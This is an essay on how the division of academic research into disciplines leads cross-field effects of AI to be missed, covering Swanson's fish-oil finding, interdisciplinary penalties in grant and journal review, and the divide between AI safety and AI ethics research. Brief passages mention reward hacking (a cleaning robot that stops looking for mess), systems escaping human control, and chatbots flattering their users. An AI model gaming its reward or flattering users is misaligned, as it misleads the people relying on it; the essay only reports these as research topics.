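# Why research fields miss the cross-field effects of AI, and what has been tried to assess them together

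## Academic disciplines and effects that fall between them

Universities, journals and funders divide research into disciplines such as chemistry, psychology, economics and computer science. Most research questions fit within one discipline, but some do not, because what specialists in one discipline build or discover has consequences that only specialists in another study. These consequences are cross-field effects.

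Artificial intelligence (AI) has many effects that fall between academic disciplines. For example, engineers build a system that writes software, and labour economists study what happens to programmers' pay. Governments have faced this problem with other technologies and hazards, and have set up institutions to review them across disciplines. Two of the best known are the Office of Technology Assessment, which served the US Congress from 1972 to 1995, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Whether anyone notices a cross-field effect depends a good deal on how universities organise research, which scholars have debated since at least the 1960s.

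### What a discipline is in practice

Krishnan (2009), in *What are Academic Disciplines?*, listed six characteristics of a discipline: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge about it, theories that organise that knowledge, a technical vocabulary, its own research methods, and some institutional form, meaning taught subjects, departments and professional associations. Few disciplines have all six in equal measure. English literature, for example, counts as a discipline even though it lacks a unifying method and a stable object of research. Krishnan thought the institutional form was perhaps the most crucial, because without it a field cannot continue from one generation to the next.

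The sociologist Jerry Jacobs, in *In Defense of Disciplines* (2013), defines a discipline as a broadly accepted field of study with degree-granting departments in a large number of colleges and universities. Although astronomy is far older than most university subjects, he counts it as less well established than physics, because in 2009 only 119 US institutions offered a degree in astronomy or astrophysics, compared with more than 800 in physics. Demography has journals, conferences and a scholarly association, but it doesn't meet the definition because it has no stand-alone departments and no undergraduate degree. A new demographer therefore has to find a post in a neighbouring department, usually sociology, and convince the faculty there to hire her.

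Jacobs adopted the social theorist Stephen Turner's idea that a discipline needs an "internal labor market", in which departments normally hire people with a degree in the field. Turner even called disciplines cartels, which control employment by shutting out job-seekers trained elsewhere.

Suppose a doctoral student in computer science wants to find out whether an AI tutor changes how children learn to read. If she wants a post in her own field, the hiring committee will consist mostly of computer scientists, who will give the most credit to publications in the journals and conferences they read themselves. Her papers must also pass peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper or a grant proposal before it is published or funded. Some reviewers will know how the tutor works and others will know how children learn to read, but an editor may struggle to find one who knows both. Her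 grant proposal meets a similar difficulty, since many funders sort proposals into panels by field. The project can run into trouble at each stage even if nobody dislikes it, because each person may judge only the part they understand.

Drawing on their experience as authors, reviewers and editors in management research, Post, Wickert and colleagues (2026) wrote that interdisciplinary papers often face a high bar. They did not measure this, but other researchers have tried to measure the penalty for interdisciplinary work in grant and journal decisions.

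### Multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work

Krishnan reports that the political scientists Mattei Dogan and Robert Pahre proposed banishing the word "interdisciplinary" because people use it so loosely. In multidisciplinary work, several disciplines study one question side by side, each with its own methods, whereas interdisciplinary researchers combine concepts, data or methods from several disciplines in one piece of work.

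The response to AIDS was multidisciplinary in this sense. Jacobs describes how laboratory scientists developed the drug combinations that suppress the virus, while epidemiologists mapped how the epidemic was likely to spread through social networks. He doubts that either group needed extensive training in the other's subject. They needed to know of each other's work, and could learn of it through conferences, review articles and research centres.

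Behavioural economics, which brings psychological findings into economic models, is the standard example of an interdisciplinary field, but the size of the overlap depends on the measure. *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities* reports that 51 percent of a sample of behavioural economics papers had co-authors from different fields. Among papers published in 2012, 71 percent cited both economics and psychology.

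Multidisciplinary rather than interdisciplinary work is often enough to study a cross-field effect, provided someone has already seen that its two parts are connected. That was easy with AIDS, since everyone could see the epidemic, but it is much harder when the effect has no name yet.

### Campbell's fish scales

In 1969 the social psychologist Donald Campbell published an essay on the "ethnocentrism of disciplines", his term for academics' tribal loyalty to their own departments and associations. Jacobs reproduces the essay's two drawings. The first shows disciplines as Campbell saw them, each a tight cluster of overlapping specialities with empty space between the clusters. The second shows the specialities spread out evenly, each slightly overlapping its neighbours like the scales of a fish.

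Each discipline has a rough ranking of topics, and scholars who want to advance their careers work on those near the top. They end up duplicating one another's work and neglecting topics at the discipline's edges. CASTAC's *Academography and Disciplinary Ethnocentrism* (2017), a post on an anthropology blog, quotes Campbell's description of the result as "a redundant piling up of highly similar specialties leaving interdisciplinary gaps".

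Hodgson (2022), in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge*, explains that Campbell argued for focused specialisms that cross the boundaries between disciplines, and against interdisciplinarity without limits. Each scale on Campbell's fish represents a speciality as narrow as any other, but one that can span two disciplines. The "omniscience" in his title refers to what the specialities cover together, not to what any one scholar knows.

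Jacobs finds Campbell's picture attractive but mostly wrong. Campbell never listed the important topics he thought scholars were neglecting, and he offered no evidence that disciplines were failing. He also described disciplines as a "hodgepodge" of loosely connected groups, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they force their members toward a single centre. Jacobs argues that if disciplines were surrounded by empty space, ambitious scholars would move in and claim it, just as tribes expand. Researchers also follow funding into topics that the public has come to see as urgent.

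Jacobs prefers the view that disciplines normally overlap, which appears in two other contributions to the same 1969 volume. One is by the volume's editors, Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif. In the other, the psychologist Stanley Milgram described his experiment on how many acquaintances link two strangers, and noted that city planners, political scientists, historians and others all felt free to work on the problem. Jacobs's own example is education, which psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists, political scientists and economists have all studied, as have the faculty of education schools.

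Jacobs has the better argument about voids between disciplines. But right after presenting his drawing, Campbell allowed that the topics in between may get attention, and that the problem may instead be that people in different fields ignore one another's contributions. The example of education does not refute this weaker claim. Two groups can each study their half of a subject thoroughly, leaving no visible gap, and still miss what follows from combining the halves. Campbell gave no example of this, but a library and information scientist found one some years later.

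### Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge

In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Don Swanson revisited an argument he had published three years earlier about "undiscovered public knowledge", his term for conclusions that follow from published papers but that no one has yet drawn.

One body of papers may show that A affects B, and another that B affects C. If neither group of researchers reads or cites the other's work, nobody is in a position to ask whether A affects C. Two bodies of papers related in this way are complementary literatures, each containing half of a finding. The link from A to C remains a hypothesis until someone tests it.

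In Swanson's example, A was dietary fish oil. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous and platelets less prone to clump, and that it affected how blood vessels react. Those changes were B. C was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small arteries of the fingers and toes spasm in the cold, turning the skin white and numb. Papers on Raynaud's reported that many patients had unusually viscous blood and platelets that clumped easily. Together, the two sets of papers implied that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. According to Swanson, nobody had proposed this before.

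Three researchers at Albany Medical College, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah, then tested the idea in a controlled trial of 32 patients. They concluded in a 1988 report that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), describes a double-blind design, in which neither patients nor doctors know who receives which treatment. Patients were randomly assigned to take either 12 capsules of fish oil a day or an olive oil placebo.

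Swanson took the trial as support for his main point, and it does offer limited support. The trial was small, with 32 patients in two groups, and the patients had two forms of the condition, one that occurs alone and one that accompanies another disease. It also tested the link from A to C, and a good result for that link does not prove that B is the reason. Swanson's letter does not claim that the Albany group got the idea from him. Their report gives its own rationale, that the fatty acids in fish oil improve how blood vessels respond when the blood supply runs short, so clinicians may have been close to joining the two halves without help.

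Fish oil and Raynaud's both belong to medicine, so the departmental boundaries Campbell describes cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers in different specialities of one discipline can know as little about each other's work as researchers in different disciplines do.

The procedure has two weaknesses. First, A may not affect C even if A affects B and B affects C, because the effect on B may be too small to matter for C, or A may also act on C by another route in the opposite direction. Such a chain is a reason to run an experiment. Second, there are many candidate pairs. Jacobs (2014), in *New book — In Defense of Disciplines, by Jerry A. Jacobs*, put the number of peer-reviewed academic journals at more than 27,000. If each journal stood for one literature, 27,000 journals would form about 364 million pairs, most of which presumably hold nothing of interest. Researchers need a reason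 to look at a particular pair, and often the reason is that someone happens to know both literatures.

### Smoke and sunlight

The effects of nuclear weapons form a similar chain. Weapons physicists and fire researchers knew that a nuclear explosion sets cities and forests alight, as the bombing of Hiroshima had shown in 1945. Atmospheric chemists and physicists knew that smoke high in the air absorbs sunlight. Agronomists studied what darkness and cold do to a harvest.

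The first paper to trace this chain of effects and be taken up by other scientists appeared in 1982, 37 years after Hiroshima. Paul Crutzen and John Birks, both atmospheric chemists, argued in the environmental journal *Ambio* that smoke from forests, cities and stores of oil and gas burning after a nuclear war could darken the sky over much of the Northern Hemisphere for weeks. Crutzen had already studied the gases that burning vegetation releases, so he was thinking about fires when he came to the question. The next year a group led by Richard Turco calculated the fall in temperature and named the effect nuclear winter. Scientists later disputed how severe the cooling would be and how long it would last.

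The division between disciplines does not fully explain the delay. Governments also kept much of the weapons research secret, while Swanson's medical papers were public. But the link Crutzen and Birks made did not depend on secret data, since it had been publicly known for decades that cities burn and that smoke blocks light.

### The defence of disciplines

One response to such cases is to break up departments and reorganize the university around problems. Jacobs wrote his book against that response. He first argues that disciplines help maintain standards, quoting Turner, who also called disciplines cartels, on how people trained in fundamentally the same way can judge the quality of one another's work. A reader who knows what a good clinical trial looks like can spot a bad one. Without shared training, the reviewer of a paper that spans two fields has to accept half of it on trust. Jacobs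 adds that many advances come from deeper work within a field, without borrowing from outside.

Jacobs argues that disciplines are open to one another. They control hiring but have no means of controlling topics, so sociologists and anthropologists could not stop economists from writing about the family. He compares disciplines to dormitory residents who "raid each other's closets and borrow each other's clothes". For example, Jacobs (2017), in *The Role of Disciplines in Interdisciplinary Exchange*, reports that education researchers quickly cite the work of prominent psychologists and sociologists, though the evidence for economists is less clear.

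Jacobs also argues that interdisciplinary units tend to become disciplines like those they set out to replace. Communications began as a mixed field whose teachers had degrees in many subjects, but by 2004 nearly 70 percent of the faculty in US communications programmes held a doctorate in communications. Hundreds of new journals combine several fields, but each covers a very narrow topic. Schools of education have brought together every relevant field for a century, and the problems of American schooling remain. Jacobs also warns that a university made up of problem-centred units would shift power from professors to deans and presidents.

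The same problem occurs within interdisciplinary work. The CASTAC post's author, who studies universities, found to his dismay that people who study science and technology and people who study university politics hardly read each other, although both fields are interdisciplinary and their subjects overlap. The Social Science Research Council's *Interdisciplinary Research*, which reports on a study of interdisciplinary centres and programmes funded by the US National Science Foundation, concludes that many of them were "merely reconfigurations of old studies".

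Taken together, this is a strong case against abolishing departments, but a weaker answer to Swanson. Citation counts record the ideas that crossed from one field to another, not those that should have crossed but didn't. The forces Jacobs relies on (competition, prestige and research money) also start to work only once people recognise a problem, so a university whose disciplines share ideas can still be slow to see an effect for the first time. People recognised the problems of education long ago, but they did not recognise the use of fish oil for Raynaud's, or the effects of smoke after a nuclear war, until someone wrote about them.

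### A technology used in every sector

The fish oil and smoke cases each involved one chain, but a technology that people use in every sector produces many. As an invented example, suppose that a type of AI system has ten properties that matter to the people around it, such as writing fluently or answering chemistry questions from anyone who asks, and that people use it in twenty sectors. That makes 200 combinations of property and sector, any of which could start a cross-field effect. Effects can then pass from one sector to another, as when a change in how schools teach alters whom employers can hire. Twenty sectors allow 380 such links, counting each direction separately. The real number of combinations grows with every new use.

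People who work in machine learning, the branch of computer science that trains systems on data, have most of the knowledge about what causes these effects. Knowledge of the effects themselves is scattered across medicine, law, education, finance and every other field whose practitioners have started to use the systems. No machine learning researcher can keep up with the research in all these fields, and few lawyers or doctors will read papers on how a company trains its models.

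The competition between disciplines that Jacobs describes should lead researchers to study many of the combinations. Radiologists will study software that reads scans, because scans are their subject, and legal scholars will study machine-written briefs. The combinations most at risk of being missed are those in which the link between two fields looks minor to researchers in both. Engineers could regard a chatbot's habit of flattering its users as a flaw in quality, and psychiatrists had little reason to read about it until patients began to mention their chatbots.

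## How interdisciplinary grant proposals and papers fare in review

Many academics believe that reviewers mark down interdisciplinary grant proposals and papers. For a long time this was hard to check, because outsiders could usually see only funded proposals and published papers. Two teams have since obtained the rejected work as well, one from an Australian funder and the other from a British publisher of physics journals.

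### Grant proposals in Australia

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The programme suits a study of interdisciplinary funding because it funds basic research in every academic field through a single annual national competition. It receives about 3,500 proposals a round and funds roughly 15 to 20 percent of them.

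Applicants have to choose at least one research field from a list of 1,238 and state what percentage of the project belongs to each. The list is arranged like a family tree. For example, "Phylogeny and Comparative Analysis" is one of 12 fields in the group Evolutionary Biology, which is one of nine groups in the division Biological Sciences. Bromham and her colleagues, who are biologists, borrowed a formula that ecologists use to compare the biodiversity of different places. Ecologists rate a place as more diverse if its species are present in similar numbers and are only distantly related. The team replaced species with research fields and called the result interdisciplinary distance.

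The score runs from 0, for a project in a single field, to 1. For a proposal with two fields, it equals 4 × p × (1 − p) × d, where p is the share of the project in one of the fields and d is the distance between them on the tree. A project split evenly between genetics and painting, which share no branch, scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. If painting makes up only a tenth of the project, the score drops to 0.36. An even split between neighbouring fields with a distance of, say, 0.3 scores 0.3.

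The team then estimated how the chance of funding changes with the score. The curve they published is

success = logit⁻¹(−1.355 − 0.403 × score),

where logit⁻¹(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For a project in one field, x is −1.355 and the chance of funding is about 20.5 percent. It falls to 17.4 percent at a score of 0.5 and to 14.7 percent at a score of 1. Out of 1,000 proposals at each end of the scale, the council would fund about 205 of the single-field ones and 147 of the most interdisciplinary ones.

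Bromham and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. Larger teams did slightly better but were only a little more likely to propose interdisciplinary projects. Leading research universities won more grants, but the breadth of proposals hardly differed between universities, and including the university in the model changed the slope of the curve only from −0.40 to −0.39. The slope also held after adjustment for the year, the number of fields listed and the main field.

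Broader proposals had lower success rates in nearly all fields. This suggests that the gap did not come simply from averaging the success rates of the fields they combined, since averaging would have helped proposals from less successful fields and hurt those from more successful ones. Proposals that used words such as "interdisciplinary" in their titles or summaries also did worse.

The study did not measure the quality of the proposals, so the panels may have undervalued interdisciplinary projects, or they may have correctly judged that more of them were weak. Bromham and colleagues consider both explanations possible, and point out that researchers from different fields need time to build a shared vocabulary before they can plan a project. The interdisciplinarity score also depends on which fields applicants chose to list. An applicant who expected a penalty could have listed fewer fields,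 and one who expected a large penalty may never have applied.

A year later the Australian senator Kim Carr asked the funder in writing what it had done about the finding. According to the Australian Research Council's *Interdisciplinary projects* (2017), the council had published a statement of support for interdisciplinary research, added an option to mark a proposal as interdisciplinary on the application form, and begun recruiting assessors with interdisciplinary expertise. In 2017 the success rate across all its schemes was 18.5 percent for interdisciplinary proposals and 18.7 percent for all proposals.

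The gap is slightly larger than those figures suggest, because "all proposals" includes the interdisciplinary ones. The council also reported that 59 percent of the projects it funded were interdisciplinary, which implies a success rate of about 19.0 percent for the rest, still only half a point above the interdisciplinary rate. This comparison is less informative than the earlier study, because a tick on a form doesn't distinguish a biochemist who borrows a method from genetics from a geneticist who works with painters. If more than half of all applicants tick the box, many of their projects probably combine closely related fields, where the 2016 curve would predict a small penalty anyway.

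### Manuscripts at physics journals

The result for proposals may not apply to journals, because reviewers of a finished paper can see whether the work succeeded. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) analysed 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 Institute of Physics Publishing journals between 2018 and 2022, along with the reviewers' recommendations and the final decisions.

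Earlier studies may have disagreed partly because a paper can be interdisciplinary in more than one way, so one study measured two. Topic breadth is the mix of fields in a paper's title and abstract, and reference breadth is the mix of fields in the papers it cites. A physics paper about how a new sensor could change hospital care has a broad topic but narrow references if it cites only physics. A paper on magnets that uses statistical methods from biology has a narrow topic and broader references.

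For both measures they used an index that resembles the Australian one:

I = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ.

Here pᵢ is the share of the paper (or of its references) in field i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields i and j, estimated from how often the two appear together in other articles. A paper split evenly between two fields with a similarity of 0.2 scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.4.

Manuscripts with broader topics were less likely to be accepted. A one standard deviation increase in topic breadth (0.215 on the scale) was associated with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance of acceptance, while a one standard deviation increase in reference breadth was associated with a 0.9 point higher chance. Reviewers' recommendations followed the same pattern, falling 0.4 points with topic breadth and rising 0.7 points with reference breadth.

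In the full model, each extra standard deviation of reference breadth removes a little under half of the penalty for broad topics, so the penalty almost disappears for a manuscript whose references are two standard deviations broader than average. Manuscripts with broad topics and narrow references fared worst.

These effects are small, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that fear of a penalty should not deter anyone from interdisciplinary work, at least for publishing. However, the topic penalty may be larger than they measured. They could identify a manuscript's fields only if they found it in a public index, and a rejected manuscript appears there only if its authors publish it elsewhere or post it online. Rejected manuscripts made up 60.5 percent of the journals' submissions but only 45.1 percent of the sample. If the broadest rejected manuscripts were the most likely to be missing, the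 sample understates the penalty.

The publisher also works mostly in the physical sciences, where few papers combine very distant fields. Machine learning and psychiatry are further apart than most combinations in these data, and the Australian results suggest that distance matters.

### Why interdisciplinary journals impose no topic penalty

The topic penalty comes from journals that cover one subject. Xiang and colleagues counted 28 of the 62 journals as interdisciplinary because the publisher either labelled them that way or listed them under several subjects. At those journals, broader manuscripts did better by both measures of breadth. At the other 34, broader manuscripts were less likely to be accepted, again by both measures, although reviewers did not mark down broad references.

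That last result doesn't fit well with the authors' advice that citing widely helps at any kind of journal. Citing widely seems to help with the reviewers, but at single-subject journals it doesn't help with the final decision.

The authors suggest two reasons for the difference between journals. First, reviewers at a single-subject journal apply their own discipline's criteria, so they may give no credit for a merit that belongs to another field. For instance, a physicist can judge whether a sensor is accurate but may not know whether a hospital needs it. Reviewers for an interdisciplinary journal are more likely to see both merits. Second, the same physicist may read more generously when she knows that the journal wants interdisciplinary papers.

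A third possibility is that authors send their best broad papers to interdisciplinary journals, in which case broad papers would do well there even if reviewers didn't favor breadth. Xiang and colleagues controlled for authors' publication and citation records, but these are rough measures of a particular manuscript's quality.

Publishing in an interdisciplinary journal does not help researchers much if their employers give it little credit. Managers at British business schools often judge staff by a ranked list of journals. *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015) describes a study of these schools by Ismael Rafols and colleagues, which found that the top-ranked journals covered a narrower range of subjects than the lower-ranked ones. As a result, departments that stuck to their discipline got better assessments than departments that mixed several. Rafols and colleagues concluded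 that such lists systematically disfavour interdisciplinary work.

Du, Head and Brede (2025), in *Research in Medicine*, found a similar pattern in medical journals. They mapped how often articles covered two kinds of disease together in 1999, 2010 and 2022, and compared the top 10 percent of journals with the rest. In all three years, the links between diseases were somewhat weaker in the top journals. This may have little bearing on interdisciplinary work, since an article on diabetes and stroke can stay entirely within medicine. It also does not show whether the top journals rejected broader papers or received fewer of them.

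### What happens to interdisciplinary careers

A few points' difference at each review could add up over a career. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who received a biomedical PhD between 1970 and 2013. They scored each person's early papers by the share of references outside the paper's main discipline, and treated a publishing career as over after five years without a publication.

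Half of the most interdisciplinary 1 percent of researchers had stopped publishing by the eighth year after their doctorate. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped earlier than the moderate group, so extreme specialisation seems risky too.

Many of the departures came around the time universities decide whether to give researchers permanent posts. Poor reception of the papers does not obviously explain the departures. Papers that were more interdisciplinary were less likely to be in the bottom quarter for citations, though about two thirds of that advantage was the difference between papers that cited no other discipline and those that cited at least one.

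The early departures also remove potential supervisors for the next generation, since students of interdisciplinary supervisors tend to do interdisciplinary work themselves. Those who stay tend to narrow their research, especially in the first few years. Biomedical research has still become more interdisciplinary, but Berkes and colleagues found that this is mostly because people who started as specialists broadened later. Interdisciplinary papers did less to protect these researchers from low citation counts than they did for people who had worked that way from the start.

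Someone who stops publishing may have taken a good job in a company or a hospital, so the figures don't necessarily show failed careers. The study also covers only biomedicine, and it can't separate the effect of interdisciplinary work from the effect of whatever led people to choose it.

### The evidence from UK grants

British data, by contrast, suggest that interdisciplinary researchers do better in funding. In *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) studied 44,419 grants awarded between 2006 and 2018 by the seven UK research councils, each of which covers a broad area such as medicine or the arts and humanities. They counted researchers as interdisciplinary if they had won money from at least two councils, and paired each one with a researcher funded by only one. They matched the pairs on the number and size of their grants,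 the length of their projects, the size of their teams and how much funding their university received.

Across 958 pairs, the interdisciplinary researchers published about as many papers as their counterparts, but other researchers cited those papers less in the first five years. Sun and colleagues then matched 709 pairs on their record up to 2010, this time including publications and citations. From 2011 to 2018, the interdisciplinary researchers in these pairs won more and larger grants. The team describes them as possible "late bloomers".

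This does not contradict the Australian result, because Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals. They acknowledge that interdisciplinary researchers may still fail more often per proposal and make up for it by applying more often. A researcher whose work suits two councils can also apply to either.

The British result is compatible with the biomedical one for a similar reason. Researchers need at least two grants to win money from two councils, so Sun's interdisciplinary group contains only people who had already got through the early years. The comparison leaves out anyone who gave up after one failed application or never got a post from which to apply. The long-run advantage may be real for those who last and still be a poor guide for a new PhD deciding what to work on.

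The definition is also so loose that a chemist who wins one grant for pure chemistry and another for pure medicine counts as interdisciplinary, although neither project combines the two subjects. The Australian score would put both projects near zero.

*The interdisciplinarity dilemma* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2022) studied researchers at the University of Florida between 2008 and 2013. Those whose papers drew on more disciplines won more grants but earned less than colleagues at a similar stage of their careers.

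Fontana and colleagues also compared papers by the same author, which removes differences in talent. Papers that cited more disciplines received more citations. Those that spread their references evenly across disciplines received fewer citations, but from a wider range of fields. Those that joined distant disciplines received fewer citations, from a narrower range of fields. Cross-field effects often involve distant disciplines, so a paper that identifies such an effect may struggle to find readers in either discipline even after it passes review.

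### Weighing the explanations

One explanation for the penalty on interdisciplinary work is that reviewers from a single subject can judge only part of it. Xiang and colleagues report that Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022) found a smaller penalty for interdisciplinary proposals when there are no disciplinary panels. Together with the results from interdisciplinary journals, this is fairly good evidence that the choice of reviewers affects the outcome. Some funders run separate programmes for cross-field research, including research on AI, so that it does not have to compete with single-field proposals.

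An interdisciplinary author also has several audiences to please. *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Teplitskiy on "the difficulty of pleasing multiple audiences". For example, a computer scientist reviewing the doctoral student's paper on the AI tutor may ask her to compare the tutor with other systems, while an education researcher may ask for a trial in more classrooms and a longer follow-up. Both requests are reasonable, but she may lack the money or space to satisfy both. Even a panel with all the right expertise could reject her paper because each expert finds something missing.

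The effect of references fits this explanation. Xiang and colleagues suggest that reviewers from different disciplines expect their own discipline to be cited, and broad references would satisfy them. Broad references could also be a sign that the authors know both subjects well.

The remaining explanation is that interdisciplinary work is weaker on average, because someone who divides her time between two fields may master neither. Economists and sociologists have found comparable effects in other markets. In some, including wine, producers who work across several categories seem both to make a worse product and to face prejudice from buyers.

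Citation counts do not settle the matter. The biomedical papers were cited often, but if reviewers are harder on interdisciplinary papers, the ones that get published should be better than average. The British papers did worse, but their citations were counted over only five years, and some studies have found that interdisciplinary papers take longer to gain recognition.

I think reviewers explain more of the penalty against interdisciplinary work than its quality does, because the penalty varies with the kind of panel or journal. If the work were worse, a mixed panel should notice it too. A funder could test this by sending the same proposals to a disciplinary panel and a mixed one and comparing the scores. Panels are easy to assign at random, whereas Xiang and colleagues rightly say that it is hard to imagine an experiment that makes manuscripts interdisciplinary at random without changing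 anything else about them.

The measured penalties in review are too small to explain on their own why a whole field misses an effect. An author who reads and cites both literatures, as Swanson did with fish oil, writes the kind of paper that did comparatively well at the physics journals. A machine-learning researcher who worries about psychiatric harm but has read no psychiatry is in a worse position and may not know whom to ask.

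### Position papers and preprints in AI

Much of the research on AI appears at computer science conferences, which these studies barely cover. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, the study of how people build and maintain programs. In *Not real or too soft?*, Hyrynsalmi, Liebel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 73 researchers about publishing work that combines software engineering with subjects such as psychology and education. Respondents described difficulties with how reviewers saw their topics and with the reviewing itself. They asked for clearer submission guidelines and new places to publish interdisciplinary work.

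The survey can't show how common these difficulties are. The team emailed about 615 researchers and got 53 replies, then found the other 20 respondents through social media. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

Cross-field arguments also fit poorly at machine-learning conferences, where a typical paper presents a new method and reports how well it performs on standard tests. A paper arguing that chatbots could worsen some mental illnesses, or that a training method will change the labour market, may have no such results, and a reviewer who looks for them will think the paper lacks substance.

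The International Conference on Machine Learning opened a track for position papers in 2024, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems added one in 2025. A position paper argues for a view about the field instead of presenting new results, and the organisers ask reviewers to judge how well the paper supports its view, whether or not they agree with it.

Position-paper tracks at machine-learning conferences should help interdisciplinary papers for the same reason that interdisciplinary journals seem to, which is that reviewers know they are reading a different kind of paper. But the tracks were set up for arguments, not for work across fields, and most of the reviewers are still machine-learning researchers. They can tell whether an author has described a chatbot's training correctly, but they are less likely to notice that she has misunderstood a diagnosis. Psychiatrists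 also have little reason to read the proceedings or, given how departments hire, to write for them.

Computer scientists also post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before peer review. Its moderators check that a paper is suitable but do not review it in detail. In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review and been accepted by a journal or conference. Review at a workshop, a smaller meeting often attached to a conference, would generally not be enough.

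arXiv's staff said that generative AI had made such papers quick to produce, and that the archive was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, most of them little more than annotated bibliographies. They did not consider the rule a policy change, because arXiv had never formally promised to accept either kind of paper and had admitted them at its moderators' discretion.

The rule does not apply to papers that report original research, so a team that runs an experiment on how chatbots respond to delusional users can still post the results straight away. But a cross-field argument may rest on existing papers alone, as Swanson's fish oil proposal did. Today, a moderator could well class a similar proposal about AI as a review or position paper, which would have to pass peer review before it appeared in arXiv's computer science section.

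The delay may be months for an author with access to a position-paper track, but it could be much longer for an economist, whose journals are often slow. She can put the paper on her own website or another archive, but fewer computer scientists will come across it there.

The rule may also help some readers from other fields. A lawyer who wants to learn about machine learning would have trouble telling a careful survey from one that a language model wrote in an afternoon, so a smaller number of reviewed surveys would be more useful to her than many unreviewed ones. Whether the rule helps more than it hurts depends mostly on how well conferences and journals treat cross-field papers, and nobody seems to have measured that for machine learning.

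How interdisciplinary papers fare in review has probably also become harder to measure. Xiang and colleagues could include a rejected manuscript only if it had appeared elsewhere or on an archive such as arXiv. Many of the position papers that computer science venues reject will now have no such public copy.

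## AI safety and AI ethics as two separate literatures

Most researchers who study the risks of AI belong to one of two communities. AI safety researchers mainly study systems that malfunction, escape human control or help people do harm on purpose. AI ethics researchers mainly study fairness, accountability and the harm that systems already in use do to people. Neither community is a discipline in Jacobs's sense, because few universities have a department for either. Both draw on several disciplines, in different proportions. The two communities have argued for years about which risks deserve attention.

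If AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom read each other's work, their papers may be complementary literatures, like those on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Two teams have tried to measure how separate these communities are.

### Where the two communities came from

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that building such a machine could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so people should learn how to control one before anyone builds it.

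In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers turned this worry into five engineering problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess might stop looking. Another was scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system that does more work than they have time to check. Many early supporters of this research came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time.

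AI ethics grew out of applied ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape and live with their technologies. Its researchers usually start from a system that a company or government already uses and ask whom its mistakes harm. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

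The two communities also publish in different places. Ethics researchers have two main conferences, both started in 2018: the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. Safety researchers submit papers to the large machine-learning conferences and often release new work as preprints or blog posts without peer review.

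### The complaints on each side

Many AI ethics researchers say that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm. Money, talent and public attention are limited, so whatever goes to preventing an unlikely disaster cannot go to helping people whom automated systems have already treated unfairly, many of them from marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with a danger that may never arrive. Some ethics papers also argue that people who worry about losing control of AI credit it with abilities that current systems often lack, though this objection weakens as the systems improve.

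The distraction argument depends on the two communities competing for the same money and attention. This is doubtful for money, since a donor who funds safety research out of fear of extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic prevention, not fairness research. It is more plausible for attention, since legislators can hold only so many hearings and journalists can write only so many articles. But public alarm about one kind of risk could also make people more willing to hear about another. Neither team measured whether attention to one community's concerns reduces attention to the other's.

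Many safety researchers say that AI ethics gives engineers little to act on. They argue that changing a model's training can't remove a harm caused by an unjust institution, and that a programmer can't tell from a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" what code to write. This is a fair description of some structural critique, though a regulator or an employer may be able to act on advice that an engineer can't use. It doesn't describe the whole field. AI ethics researchers developed datasheets, which record where a dataset came from, and model cards, which report how well a model works for different groups of people. They have also worked out the mathematics of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

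Safety and ethics researchers disagree partly about where to look for the cause of a failure. Suppose a company trains a program to pick job applicants who resemble its past recruits, and the program rejects most women. A safety researcher might say that the designers specified the wrong objective. An ethics researcher might point to the company's history of not hiring women, and ask who chose the objective and whose interests it serves. Both accounts are correct, and the company would need both to fix the problem properly.

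The two sides may disagree less about the risks themselves than their arguments suggest. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers about four risks, including human extinction, biased decisions and the erosion of people's skills. They sorted the researchers by type of work into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative (mainly philosophical) groups. The groups they compared gave similar answers about how serious each risk was, although governance researchers thought the risks were closer in time. But most respondents came through a conference for people interested in both safety and ethics, so the survey probably missed those most hostile to the other side.

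### Who writes papers with whom

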